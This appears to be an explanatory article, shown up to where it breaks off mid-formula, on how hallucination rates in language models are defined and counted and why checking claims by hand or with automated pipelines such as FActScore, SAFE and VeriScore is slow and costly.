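# Measuring hallucinations in language models with other models, and why checking facts is still slow

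## What does a hallucination rate count?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word (or piece of a word). Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further to answer questions usefully. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, the pretraining text isn't labeled true or false, so the model learns how fluent writing tends to continue. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows regular patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. The model can still complete the sentence "She was born on" with a date, which will be grammatical but most likely wrong.

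A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or lacks support in the reference someone checks it against. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that three chatbots answered wrongly when asked what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The same researchers proved, for a simplified setting, that a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. Later training and tools such as web search lower this rate, but not to zero.

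A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of opportunities to hallucinate. The people measuring it choose what to count for both numbers, so two very different rates for the same model can both be correct. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* covered a leaderboard on which Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, hallucinated in 4.8% of its summaries. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 64% for Grok 4 on expert-knowledge questions.

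### Factuality and faithfulness

Factuality is the agreement of a statement with what is known about the world. Faithfulness is its agreement with a document that the model was given, whether or not the document is right. The two usually go together, but Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, have a neat case where they come apart. A news text about Taylor Swift gets the title of her album wrong, printing *1988 (Taylor's Version)* for *1989 (Taylor's Version)*. A model that summarises the text and writes "1988" is faithful and factually wrong. A model that silently corrects the title to "1989" has the fact right and is unfaithful to its source. (It can also fail on both counts, for instance by adding that Swift's boyfriend, who plays professional football, is on a college team.)

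Which of the two summaries contains the hallucination depends on what the summary is for. Someone testing a tool that condenses legal contracts would probably object to the silent correction, since the tool's job is to report what the contract contains. Someone checking an encyclopedia entry would object to "1988". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes the same split between research fields. Suppose a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might mark that as a hallucination, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not.

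Faithfulness is much easier to check than factuality, because all the evidence is in one document, while the evidence for factuality could be anywhere. Grok 4's 4.8% is a faithfulness figure, so it doesn't measure whether the summarized articles were correct.

### Claims, verdicts and judges

Most answers contain several statements, some true and some false. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is asked about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and replies that Haruki Murakami won it for his masterful novels exploring alienation and surrealism. Murakami does write novels on those themes, but Jon Fosse won the prize. Grading this answer requires splitting it into claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be checked alone. Only some claims are verifiable, meaning that outside evidence about an event or state could settle them. "Murakami won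 the prize" is verifiable, but "masterful" is an opinion, so it isn't counted.

Splitting an answer into claims requires judgement. Liu and colleagues warn against turning "X is likely true" into "X is true", which would penalise a model for a claim it had hedged. Kalai and colleagues consider answers with several vague claims a real obstacle to defining hallucination, and they avoid the problem in their proofs by using an abstract set of errors.

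Each claim then gets a verdict from a person or, increasingly, from a second language model, called a judge. Some judges are given the right answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which presents a set of short factual questions, describes a ChatGPT-based grader that compares each answer with the known truth and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Other judges have to find the evidence themselves, like the grading model with web access in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2. Judges reject some true claims and accept some false ones, so any rate based on their verdicts depends on their sensitivity (the share of true claims they accept) and specificity (the share of false claims they reject).

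A judge that has to look for evidence naturally labels claims "supported" or "unsupported", but an unsupported claim is not always false. The search may have missed the evidence, or there may be none to find. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD* that a judge which reads only the snippets on a search-results page can reject a true claim because the supporting passage is deeper in the source, in a table or a footnote. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model says that Freedonia, the invented country of a Marx Brothers film, has two million inhabitants. No document gives a population, so Liu and colleagues mark the claim "unknown" and do not count it as a hallucination.

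Suppose a judge examines 100 claims and finds support for 80, evidence against 5 and nothing on the other 15. Counting only the contradicted claims gives a hallucination rate of 5%. Counting every unsupported claim gives 20%. Leaving out the 15 unresolved claims gives 5 out of 85, or about 6%. A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which method produced it.

Fan and colleagues ask models to cite sources, and count a claim as hallucinated if the cited source cannot be found or does not support the content. By this measure, GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search hallucinates in about 30% of claims. OpenAI reports a rate below 1% in each of five subject areas for the same model with browsing, using a judge that looks for factual errors. The stricter definition explains only part of the gap, because Fan and colleagues also deliberately picked hard questions on obscure material, while OpenAI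 used prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. How much each difference contributes is unknown.

### The denominator

A model can also abstain by declining to answer or replying that it does not know. Abstentions are neither right nor wrong, so whoever calculates the rate has to decide how to count them.

Take a model that faces 100 questions, gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is:

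- 30% of all questions (30 out of 100);
- 33% of the questions it attempted (30 out of 90);
- 75% of the questions it did not get right (30 out of 40).

Researchers calculate hallucination rates with three different denominators. OpenAI reports errors as a share of all questions. *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), divides by the questions a model did not refuse. Jackson and colleagues divide by the questions a model did not get fully right. Grok 4 answered 39% of questions correctly, so its 64% rate covers only the other 61%, and is equivalent to about 39% of all questions.

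The choice of denominator can change which of two models looks better. The table applies each denominator to published results for two pairs of models, one pair on SimpleQA and the other on short questions that Bang and colleagues drew from Wikipedia.

| Model | Source | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | OpenAI | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
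| o4-mini | OpenAI | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | Bang and colleagues | 53% | 43% | 4% | 43% | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Bang and colleagues | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 67% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B (both from 2024) rank differently depending on the denominator of the hallucination rate, even when it is calculated from the same answers. Llama hallucinates slightly less as a share of all questions and far less as a share of questions not answered correctly, but GPT-4o hallucinates less as a share of questions attempted.

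The three rates measure different things, and none is the true rate. The rate over all questions measures how often the model produces a falsehood on this set of questions, but a model that declined every question would get a perfect score of zero. The rate over attempted questions measures how far a user can trust an answer the model gives, but a model can improve it by skipping difficult questions. The rate over questions not answered correctly measures how often the model gives a false answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one. This rate can look odd for very accurate models. A model with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no abstentions has a rate of 100%.

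Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. In the table, o4-mini is two points more accurate than the other OpenAI model but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist in large part because most popular tests give an abstention no more credit than an error, so developers who select models by their scores end up favoring models that guess.

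### Counting claims or counting answers

Evaluators of longer answers must also choose whether to report the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain a false claim. If 5% of claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of containing no false ones. On such answers, the same model would have a hallucination rate of 5% by the first measure and about 64% by the second. A model that writes longer answers will have a higher rate by the second measure even if its claims are just as reliable.

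Errors are probably not independent, since a model that misidentifies a person will also get the career and birthplace wrong. For a given rate of incorrect claims, this clustering lowers the share of responses that contain an error. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing models from 2024 and 2025, shows that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect and 22.0% of its responses had at least one major incorrect claim. With close to nine claims per response, about 70% of responses would contain an error if errors were independent. The reported 22.0% is lower partly because it counts only major errors, and presumably also because errors cluster.

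The size of an improvement also depends on whether claims or responses are counted. On that chart, gpt-5-thinking had 4.5% incorrect claims and 4.8% responses with a major error, while o3's rates were 2.8 and 4.6 times as high. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* instead reports a larger improvement for claims. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors, the new model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. The 20-claim example shows the same pattern. Cutting its error rate by a third lowers the share of answers with a falsehood from 64% to about 49%, a drop of less than a quarter.

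### The dispute over the definition

A hallucination rate depends on what "hallucination" means, and there is disagreement about that. According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers first used the word for translations that were disconnected from the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it in a similar sense. Chatbots often have no source text, and with their arrival the word spread to false statements about the world.

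Many authors now use the term that broadly. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), Horokh and Rizzo's notes on a lecture by Kalai, defines a hallucination as "false information that a language model outputs". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts both conflict with world knowledge and departure from the prompt as hallucinations.

Bang and colleagues want to separate hallucination from factual error. They say a model hallucinates only when its output is inconsistent with its training data or its input, so a model that repeats a mistake it learned in training is factually wrong but not hallucinating. They give two reasons for the distinction. First, facts change and people contest them, so judging factuality requires an outside authority that may be hard to agree on, whereas the training data is a fixed reference. Second, the remedies differ. Teaching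 a model to decline when uncertain reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while supplying it with documents can improve its factuality.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey that also uses the narrow definition and measures statements against the training data, counts even a true statement as a hallucination if that data doesn't support it. There is a logic to this, since the model was only guessing, but no user would notice the error.

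The more serious problem with the narrow definition is that outsiders can rarely inspect what a commercial model was trained on. Bang and colleagues therefore write their questions from Wikipedia and assume that the model has seen it. Fan and colleagues, who share their definition, object that a model may have learned about the same topic from somewhere else, so disagreement with a Wikipedia article does not establish disagreement with the training data. This seems right, and it means that the two camps do nearly the same thing in practice. Both compare answers with a public reference, but they choose different questions. The narrow definition limits them to material the model has almost certainly seen, so the resulting rate measures how badly the model reproduces what it was taught. The broad definition also allows questions about recent events, or about popular misconceptions that the training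 text repeats. Its rate measures how often users get falsehoods from any cause, but calculating it requires a record of the world that is itself correct.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) says rates are hard to compare across studies because there are no standard terms. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a rate should specify the reference that counts as true, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. For the album title, a study would have to state in advance whether to check it against the article or the real discography. People could follow this proposal without agreeing on what "hallucination" means.

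The two definitions largely give the same result for questions about things that do not exist. Bang and colleagues asked models about invented animals and brands. Neither training text nor facts about the world could support a description of these, so a model that gives one is hallucinating under either definition. GPT-4o described the invented things as if they were real 42% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B did so 7% of the time, but it also refused to answer more than half of the answerable Wikipedia questions.

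## Why does checking facts take so long?

Whichever definition and denominator a hallucination rate uses, calculating it means checking a large number of statements. The total cost is a product of four factors:

cost = models × prompts × claims per answer × searching and reading per claim

A modest evaluation can require a lot of checking because the numbers of models, prompts and claims per answer multiply. Ten models that each answer 500 prompts produce 5,000 answers. At 30 claims per answer, that makes 150,000 claims. Even at one minute per claim, one person would need 2,500 hours to check them all, well over a year of full-time work.

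Evaluators choose the first two factors, so they can always test fewer models or ask fewer questions. But asking fewer questions makes the measured hallucination rate less precise. If a model hallucinates in 30% of its claims, a random sample of 1,500 independent claims will usually give a rate within about 2 percentage points of the true one, while a sample of 150 may be off by about 7. Claims from the same answer aren't independent, so the real margins are wider. The other two factors depend mostly on what the models write and where the evidence is.

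### Claims per answer

A single sentence can contain many claims. In *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), people checked short biographies written by language models. One sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia says she appeared in three television shows. It contains eight claims, including that she appeared in *ASAP*, that *ASAP* is a TV show, and what *ASAP* stands for. The checkers found support in Wikipedia for four of the eight, but not for two of her supposed appearances. They set aside the last two claims because these only added detail to those two appearances.

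Checking whole sentences would be quicker than checking each claim, but ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. A checker who gives a mixed sentence a single verdict must either miss an error or reject something true.

The number of claims also varies between models. When Min and colleagues asked a dozen models for biographies of the same 500 people, GPT-4 averaged 61 claims per answer, InstructGPT (an OpenAI model from 2022) averaged 28, and the three versions of Alpaca, a small open model, averaged about 17. GPT-4's answers therefore took more than twice as much checking as InstructGPT's.

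Sampling can reduce this factor. Fan and colleagues tested models in conversations of three answers each. They judged only five claims per answer and used 100 of their 250 questions in each of three subject areas, which capped the work at 1,500 claims per model and subject. Answers to their research questions contained about 12 claims each, so at that length the cap is roughly a sixth of the claims they would otherwise have had to check. Even so, testing 17 model configurations in three subjects means checking up to 76,500 claims.

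### Searching and reading by hand

Min and colleagues hired freelancers at $15 to $25 an hour and gave each a two-hour qualification test. Checking cost about $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents for each of the 26 to 41 claims in a typical biography. If wages made up the whole $4, a biography took 10 to 16 minutes to check, and a claim took 15 to 35 seconds.

The study's design made this speed possible. A language model first split the biographies into claims, and people then corrected its output. The checkers compared the claims only with English Wikipedia. Each batch contained three models' biographies of the same person, so a checker could read up on that person once and then check all three.

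Some claims took longer to check than others. One model generated the claim that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on November 25, 2023, which can be refuted with a single Wikipedia sentence that gives the date as November 2020. Another claim was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. No sentence contradicts this, so a checker has to confirm that her page never mentions the film and that the film's page never mentions her. In a sample of 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity, a chatbot with web search, one Wikipedia sentence was enough to refute 43%, while 23% required reading a whole page.

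Checking against only one source also leads to some wrong verdicts. Min and colleagues took 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people that had no support in Wikipedia and searched the web for support. They found it for three, including the title of a memoir listed in Google Books.

Checking claims against academic sources takes much longer. Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduates to independently check 10 answers to research questions, which contained more than 120 claims. The work took "around 10 hours for both annotators". If that means ten hours each, each person spent about 5 minutes on a claim; if it means ten hours combined, each spent about 2.5 minutes. They had to understand the cited papers before they could judge whether those papers supported the claims. At their pace, one person would need between 3,200 and 6,400 hours to check the 76,500 claims above.

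The slowest fact-checking on record here is of deep research reports, which are long documents that a model with web search writes by combining many sources. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single claim in such a report can take hours to verify, and one report can contain hundreds of claims. The project took more than 400 hours of expert labor, at about $30 an hour, for 944 claims from 20 reports, or about 25 minutes and almost $13 per claim. That average includes three later rounds in which experts reconsidered disputed verdicts, but the first pass took about two thirds of the time.

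| Study | Where checkers looked for evidence | Average time per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | English Wikipedia | 15 to 35 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Cited academic papers | 2.5 or 5 minutes |
| Huang and colleagues | The research literature | 25 minutes |

These averages are rough, since they come from dividing each study's total time or pay by its number of claims. But the first and last rows still differ by a factor of at least 40. Checking the 150,000 claims in the opening example would take about 600 to 1,500 hours at the Wikipedia pace, and 62,500 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work, at the pace of the research reports.

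### Searching and reading by machine

A claim pipeline is a program that hands this work to language models and a search engine. It extracts the claims from an answer, searches for evidence on each and has a judge give the verdicts. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, measured the running time of a pipeline from 2024 called VeriScore. An average answer in their test had 14 sentences and yielded 23 claims. For each such answer, VeriScore makes:

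- 14 calls to a model that extracts claims, one per sentence;
- 23 Google searches, one per claim;
- 23 calls to a model that gives the verdicts, again one per claim.

These 60 calls take about 100 seconds. When Rajendhran and colleagues timed the process on 200 answers, the searches took 21 seconds per answer and the language models took 83. Search fees came to 1.7 cents per answer, and anyone who rents the models also pays for the model calls.

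VeriScore checks a claim in four or five seconds, several times faster than the freelancers did with Wikipedia, partly because it reads only the short snippets on the search-results page. Judges that open the documents have to process far more text. The checker that Huang and colleagues built for research reports processes about 517,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per claim, as much text as several novels. With GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, this costs $1.16 per claim.

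Checking by machine is not always cheaper. At $1.16 per claim, an answer with 23 claims would cost almost $27 to check, while the freelancers charged $4 for a biography with more claims. But the biographies were much easier to verify. For the research reports, the machine cost $1.16 per claim, compared with almost $13 for an expert.

### Delay and cost

Suppose that someone wants to compare 10 models on 500 prompts, and that the answers resemble the biographies. Checking all 5,000 answers by hand at $4 each costs $20,000 and takes 800 to 1,333 hours of work. VeriScore, at 100 seconds per answer, needs about 139 hours if it runs one answer at a time, or nearly six days. It makes 300,000 calls, and the searches among them cost about $86. (Longer answers would raise these figures, since the biographies had more claims than VeriScore's average answer.)

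Min and colleagues faced a choice of almost exactly this size. They wanted to score 6,500 biographies, most of them from models and some by people, and calculated that human checking would have cost $26,000. They used an automated method instead. (The conclusion of their paper gives the figure as $65,000, but 6,500 biographies at $4 each come to $26,000.)

A team can easily shorten the 139 hours by checking many answers at once. Checking 100 at a time will take about an hour and a half, provided that the companies supplying the models and the search engine allow that many simultaneous requests. The cost stays the same, because the pipeline still makes 300,000 calls. People can work in parallel too. Twenty freelancers could finish the job in one or two weeks, though their wages would still come to $20,000, and the qualification tests would add 40 hours.

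Delay matters much more to developers who use factuality scores in training than to someone publishing a comparison of models, who can let the pipeline run overnight. In training, a model repeatedly writes answers, receives scores and adjusts. Each adjustment has to wait for the scores, and Rajendhran and colleagues give this as a reason why slow pipelines are of limited use in training. Running steps in parallel helps only up to a point, because a pipeline has to extract a claim before it can search for evidence on it.

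### Why the work recurs

People have to repeat this work for each new model, because a verdict applies to one particular statement and the next model will make different ones. Ten new models appeared within two months while Min and colleagues were running their experiments. At $4 per biography and 500 biographies per model, checking those ten by hand would have cost another $20,000. Tests with short answers largely avoid this problem, because the same answer key works for every model.

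Verdicts also go out of date. Min and colleagues checked claims against a copy of Wikipedia from April 2023, so a newer model that correctly described a later event would look wrong. Research findings change too. Huang and colleagues plan to keep revising the labels in their collection, and to bring the experts back whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, finds that evaluations meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months, with the best models scoring too close to the maximum to be compared. For example, Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with web search correctly answers 95.1% of SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Since roughly 3% of the test's own answers are probably wrong, there is little room left for improvement.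 On LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers on well-documented topics, models in the GPT-5 family hallucinate at a rate of around 1% even without web search.

Saturation adds to the work of checking in two ways. Evaluators have to move to more obscure material, as Fan and colleagues did, where each claim takes more searching and reading to check. They also have to check more claims, because errors are rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that hallucinates in 40% of its claims and one that does so in 20%, an evaluator needs about 80 claims from each. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, which also differ by a factor of two, the evaluator needs about 4,700 from each, almost 60 times as many.

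Harder material also needs experts, and any given topic has few of them. For their research reports, Huang and colleagues recruited doctoral students who had published in the relevant area, had them write the research questions, and let them pick the reports they felt most confident about. In an earlier trial, even a specialist in one branch of language-model research (training by trial and error) was often slower and less accurate on a report about another branch (supplying models with retrieved documents). Recruiting professors instead would not have solved this, because they often knew the fine details less well than the students did.

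Assigning two experts to each report does not help much either. Huang and colleagues found that a second annotator from a slightly different specialty tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement but not accuracy. Annotators also became less attentive over long sessions. A larger budget would buy more hours, but it would not quickly produce more people who know the literature on a narrow subject.

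Automated judges reduce the need for experts but don't remove it, because someone has to find out how often the judge is wrong. The two postgraduates spent their ten hours producing verdicts that Fan and colleagues could compare with the judge's. For the legal questions, Fan and colleagues also had a person review another 100 of the judge's decisions.

A judge that passes such a test on one model's answers may do worse on another's. Min and colleagues compared several automated checkers and found that the one closest to the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was not the best for Perplexity. It is therefore risky to check a judge once and then trust it with every later model or subject.

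### Will falling prices solve the problem?

Language models are getting cheaper so fast that an optimist could expect the cost of checking to become trivial soon. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold every year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. By mid-2026, a newer OpenAI model achieved roughly the same score for $0.0004 per question, a drop of more than 700-fold (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

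How fast the price falls depends on what one measures. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, derives the 13-fold figure from five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which involves checking claims against documents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from a threefold yearly drop on one mathematics competition to a thousandfold drop in the price of tokens at some levels of performance. Still, a judge works by processing tokens, so there is no obvious reason why checking should not get cheaper too. At 13-fold a year, the cost of checking a claim in a research report would fall from $1.16 to 9 cents after one year and to less than a cent after two.

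But this affects only part of one of the four factors, the price of having a model do the reading. Search engine fees may not fall with model prices, though they are so small that this hardly matters. Lower prices don't reduce the number of models, prompts or claims, and may well increase all three. When text is cheap to generate, developers can release more models, and users can ask for a long report where they once asked for a paragraph. A report with 300 claims takes ten times as much checking as a biography with 30, if the claims are equally easy to check.

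The 13-fold figure also describes the price of a fixed level of performance, but evaluators need better judges as the material gets harder. On the research reports, Huang and colleagues found that pipelines that read only snippets cost next to nothing but gave the right verdict on just 53% to 59% of claims. Their own checker, which reads whole documents, was right on 83% with the same underlying model, and on 87% with the newer GPT-5. An evaluator who could already afford the snippet method gains little when it becomes cheaper, but falling prices do let evaluators get better verdicts for the same money by switching to a more thorough judge.

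Falling model prices don't reduce the cost of human labor. The freelancers of 2023 earned $15 to $25 an hour, and the doctoral students in the 2026 study earned about $30. A study might have a model judge check 5,000 claims from research reports at $1.16 each, and have experts check 200 of them at $13 each to measure the judge's reliability. The judge would cost $5,800 and the experts $2,600, for a total of $8,400. If model prices fell 13-fold, the total would drop to about $3,050. After a second 13-fold fall, it would still be about $2,630, with 99% going to the experts.

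## How does a model check a long answer claim by claim?

A claim pipeline has to extract the claims from an answer, rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone, search for evidence, give a verdict on each claim and turn the verdicts into a score. Cheaper models don't remove any of these steps.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Ilona Varga, a botanist invented for this example. The chatbot replies: "Ilona Varga was a Hungarian botanist. She described four species of alpine moss in 1931, and her exquisite drawings of them won a gold medal in Vienna. A museum there still displays them."

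The extractor, a language model with written instructions and a few worked examples, turns these three sentences into five claims:

- Ilona Varga was a Hungarian botanist.
- She described four species of alpine moss in 1931.
- Her drawings of them are exquisite.
- Her drawings of them won a gold medal in Vienna.
- A museum there still displays them.

"Exquisite" is an opinion, so the pipeline should drop that claim. The last claim is useless to a search engine, which has no way of knowing where "there" is or what "them" refers to. The pipeline therefore replaces the pronouns and other vague words before it searches. Suppose the search then turns up the following evidence:

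| Claim after rewriting | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ilona Varga was a Hungarian botanist. | An entry in a biographical dictionary | Supported |
| Ilona Varga described four species of alpine moss in 1931. | A species list that credits her with four mosses, all in 1934 | Unsupported |
| Ilona Varga's drawings of alpine mosses won a gold medal in Vienna. | An exhibition catalogue that lists the medal | Supported |
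| A museum in Vienna displays Ilona Varga's drawings of alpine mosses. | Nothing | Unsupported |

Two of the four claims have support, so the answer scores 50%. But a different extractor might split the second claim into "Ilona Varga described four species of alpine moss" and "Ilona Varga described them in 1931". Only the second of these would fail, so the same answer would score three out of five, or 60%.

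### FActScore

Most later pipelines follow the design that Min and colleagues introduced with their biographies. Their score for a single answer is:

f(answer) = claims that the reference source supports ÷ all claims in the answer

To compute a model's FActScore, take the share of claims that are supported in each answer, then average those shares over every prompt that the model does not decline. Each answer counts equally, however long it is. If one answer has 10 claims, all supported, and another has 40 claims, 20 of them supported, the FActScore is 75%, although only 60% of the 50 claims are supported.

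Min and colleagues use English Wikipedia as the reference source. They check whether the chosen source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, because sources sometimes disagree and users differ over which to trust. If Wikipedia had an article on Varga that left out her medal, the claim that she won it would count against the chatbot even if it were true.

The formula rests on three assumptions:

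1. Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.
2. Every claim is equally important.
3. The source does not contradict itself.

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they fit these assumptions fairly well, though not perfectly. Of the 30 unsupported claims they examined from Perplexity, five were subjective. One of these presented as fact a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman, which Wikipedia quotes. Another of the 30 failed because a Wikipedia table listed one directing award for the film *Kick*, while the text of the article mentioned several. The second assumption is the hardest to defend outside biographies, because a wrong dose in a medical answer would lower the model's score no more than a wrong publication year.

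To automate the verdicts, Min and colleagues wrote a program that retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and prompts a judge model with the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?" They tried two judges, ChatGPT and a small version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta. Some versions of the program add a word test, which hides each word of the claim in turn and uses another model, which draws on stored text, to estimate how probable the hidden word is. These versions accept a claim only if it passes both the judge and the word test.

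### An error under 2%

Min and colleagues report that their automated estimate of a model's FActScore differs by less than 2 percentage points from the score based on human verdicts. The table compares the two scores for the three models whose biographies people had checked.

| Who or what gave the verdicts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
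| LLaMA | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| LLaMA with the word test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Coin flips | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

No automated judge stays within two points of the human score for all three models. The figure of under 2% comes from using LLaMA with the word test to judge InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and using ChatGPT to judge Perplexity. Someone with a new model and no human verdicts would not know which judge to choose, so Min and colleagues recommend running both and reporting how well they agree. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across a dozen models and a set of human-written biographies, so the method is more trustworthy for ranking models than for measuring any one of them.

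A low error of this kind doesn't show that a method judges individual claims reliably. Coin flips come within 7.5 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 8.3 points for ChatGPT, much closer than LLaMA does without the word test.

Accepting an unsupported claim raises the score and rejecting a supported one lowers it, so these errors offset each other in the average. Suppose 600 of 1,000 claims are supported, and a judge rejects 100 of those 600 and accepts 100 of the other 400. It reports 600 supported claims, the correct number, even though 200 of its verdicts are wrong.

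This balance depends on the model under test. If the same judge checks a better model, with 900 supported claims out of 1,000, and makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before, it will reject 150 supported claims and accept only 25 unsupported ones, so the measured score will be 77.5% instead of 90%. A similar effect may explain why LLaMA with the word test gave nearly exact scores for the two weaker models but a score ten points too low for Perplexity.

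Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT was the better judge of individual claims, but its average was further off for two of the three models because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. An evaluator who wants to rank models might still prefer the judge whose mistakes cancel out, but finding which sentences to correct requires accurate verdicts on individual claims.

### Searching the web and leaving out opinions

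Wikipedia covers famous people well, but it is a poor reference for court rulings or recent products. In 2024, Wei and colleagues replaced it with Google in SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which they built to score answers to the LongFact prompts. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE extracts claims with essentially the same instructions as FActScore, rewrites them to remove vague references, and then checks whether each one is relevant enough to verify. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model then writes a search query for each claim, reads the snippets Google returns, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

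SAFE could find Varga's medal in an exhibition catalogue, whereas FActScore would have searched only Wikipedia. But SAFE inherited an extractor that treats nearly everything as a claim. When Song and colleagues ran the extractor on a range of texts, the claims it produced included "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". A web search couldn't confirm or refute either one, and a model that writes such sentences loses points for them.

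VeriScore, the pipeline that Song and colleagues built in response, extracts only verifiable claims. They define these as descriptions of a single event or state, with whatever details, such as time and place, are needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is therefore one claim, though FActScore would probably split it into several. The extractor reads each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns while extracting claims and needs no separate rewriting step. Each claim then serves as a search query, and the judge reads up to ten results. The judge should accept a claim only if the results support every part of it.

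Song and colleagues tested whether VeriScore's extractor leaves out unverifiable claims. It found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies written by GPT-4, but 0.03 per sentence in the model's short stories, which averaged 34 sentences, or about one claim per story. Three people also compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's, choosing the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgements.

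Keeping the details together makes claims more meaningful but harder to verify, because one search has to find evidence for all the parts and for the connection between them. Some claims can't be split at all, such as Song and colleagues' example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A search can easily confirm that Johnson was impeached, but the claim is about the impeachment's later effect.

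When people checked 320 of VeriScore's claims against the search results, they found that:

- 176 (55%) had support;
- 9 (3%) were contradicted by the results;
- 135 (42%) were inconclusive, nearly all because the results did not settle some part of the claim.

Contradictions were so rare that Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into one category, "unsupported", which is convenient for scoring. Reading VeriScore's unsupported share as a hallucination rate would give 45% for this sample, although the evidence contradicted only 3% of the claims.

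### Why precision rewards saying little

FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that have support. A chatbot that replied only "Ilona Varga was a Hungarian botanist" would score 100%, twice the longer answer's score, while telling the user less.

A model can improve its precision by stopping early. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate for all three models. They suggest that models begin with widely repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. Precision also doesn't measure how many supported claims an answer contains. Two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both had FActScores of around 40%, but Alpaca averaged 17 claims per answer and Vicuna 46. Vicuna's biographies therefore contained roughly 18 supported claims each, compared with 7 in Alpaca's.

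Precision also doesn't account for important omissions. Min and colleagues quote a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen, even though each of its claims may well be right.

SAFE's solution was to add recall, a measure of whether the answer contains enough information. Nobody can list everything that a good answer might include, so SAFE uses a target number of claims, K. If an answer has N claims and S of them have support:

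- precision: P = S ÷ N
- recall: R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R), or 0 if no claim has support

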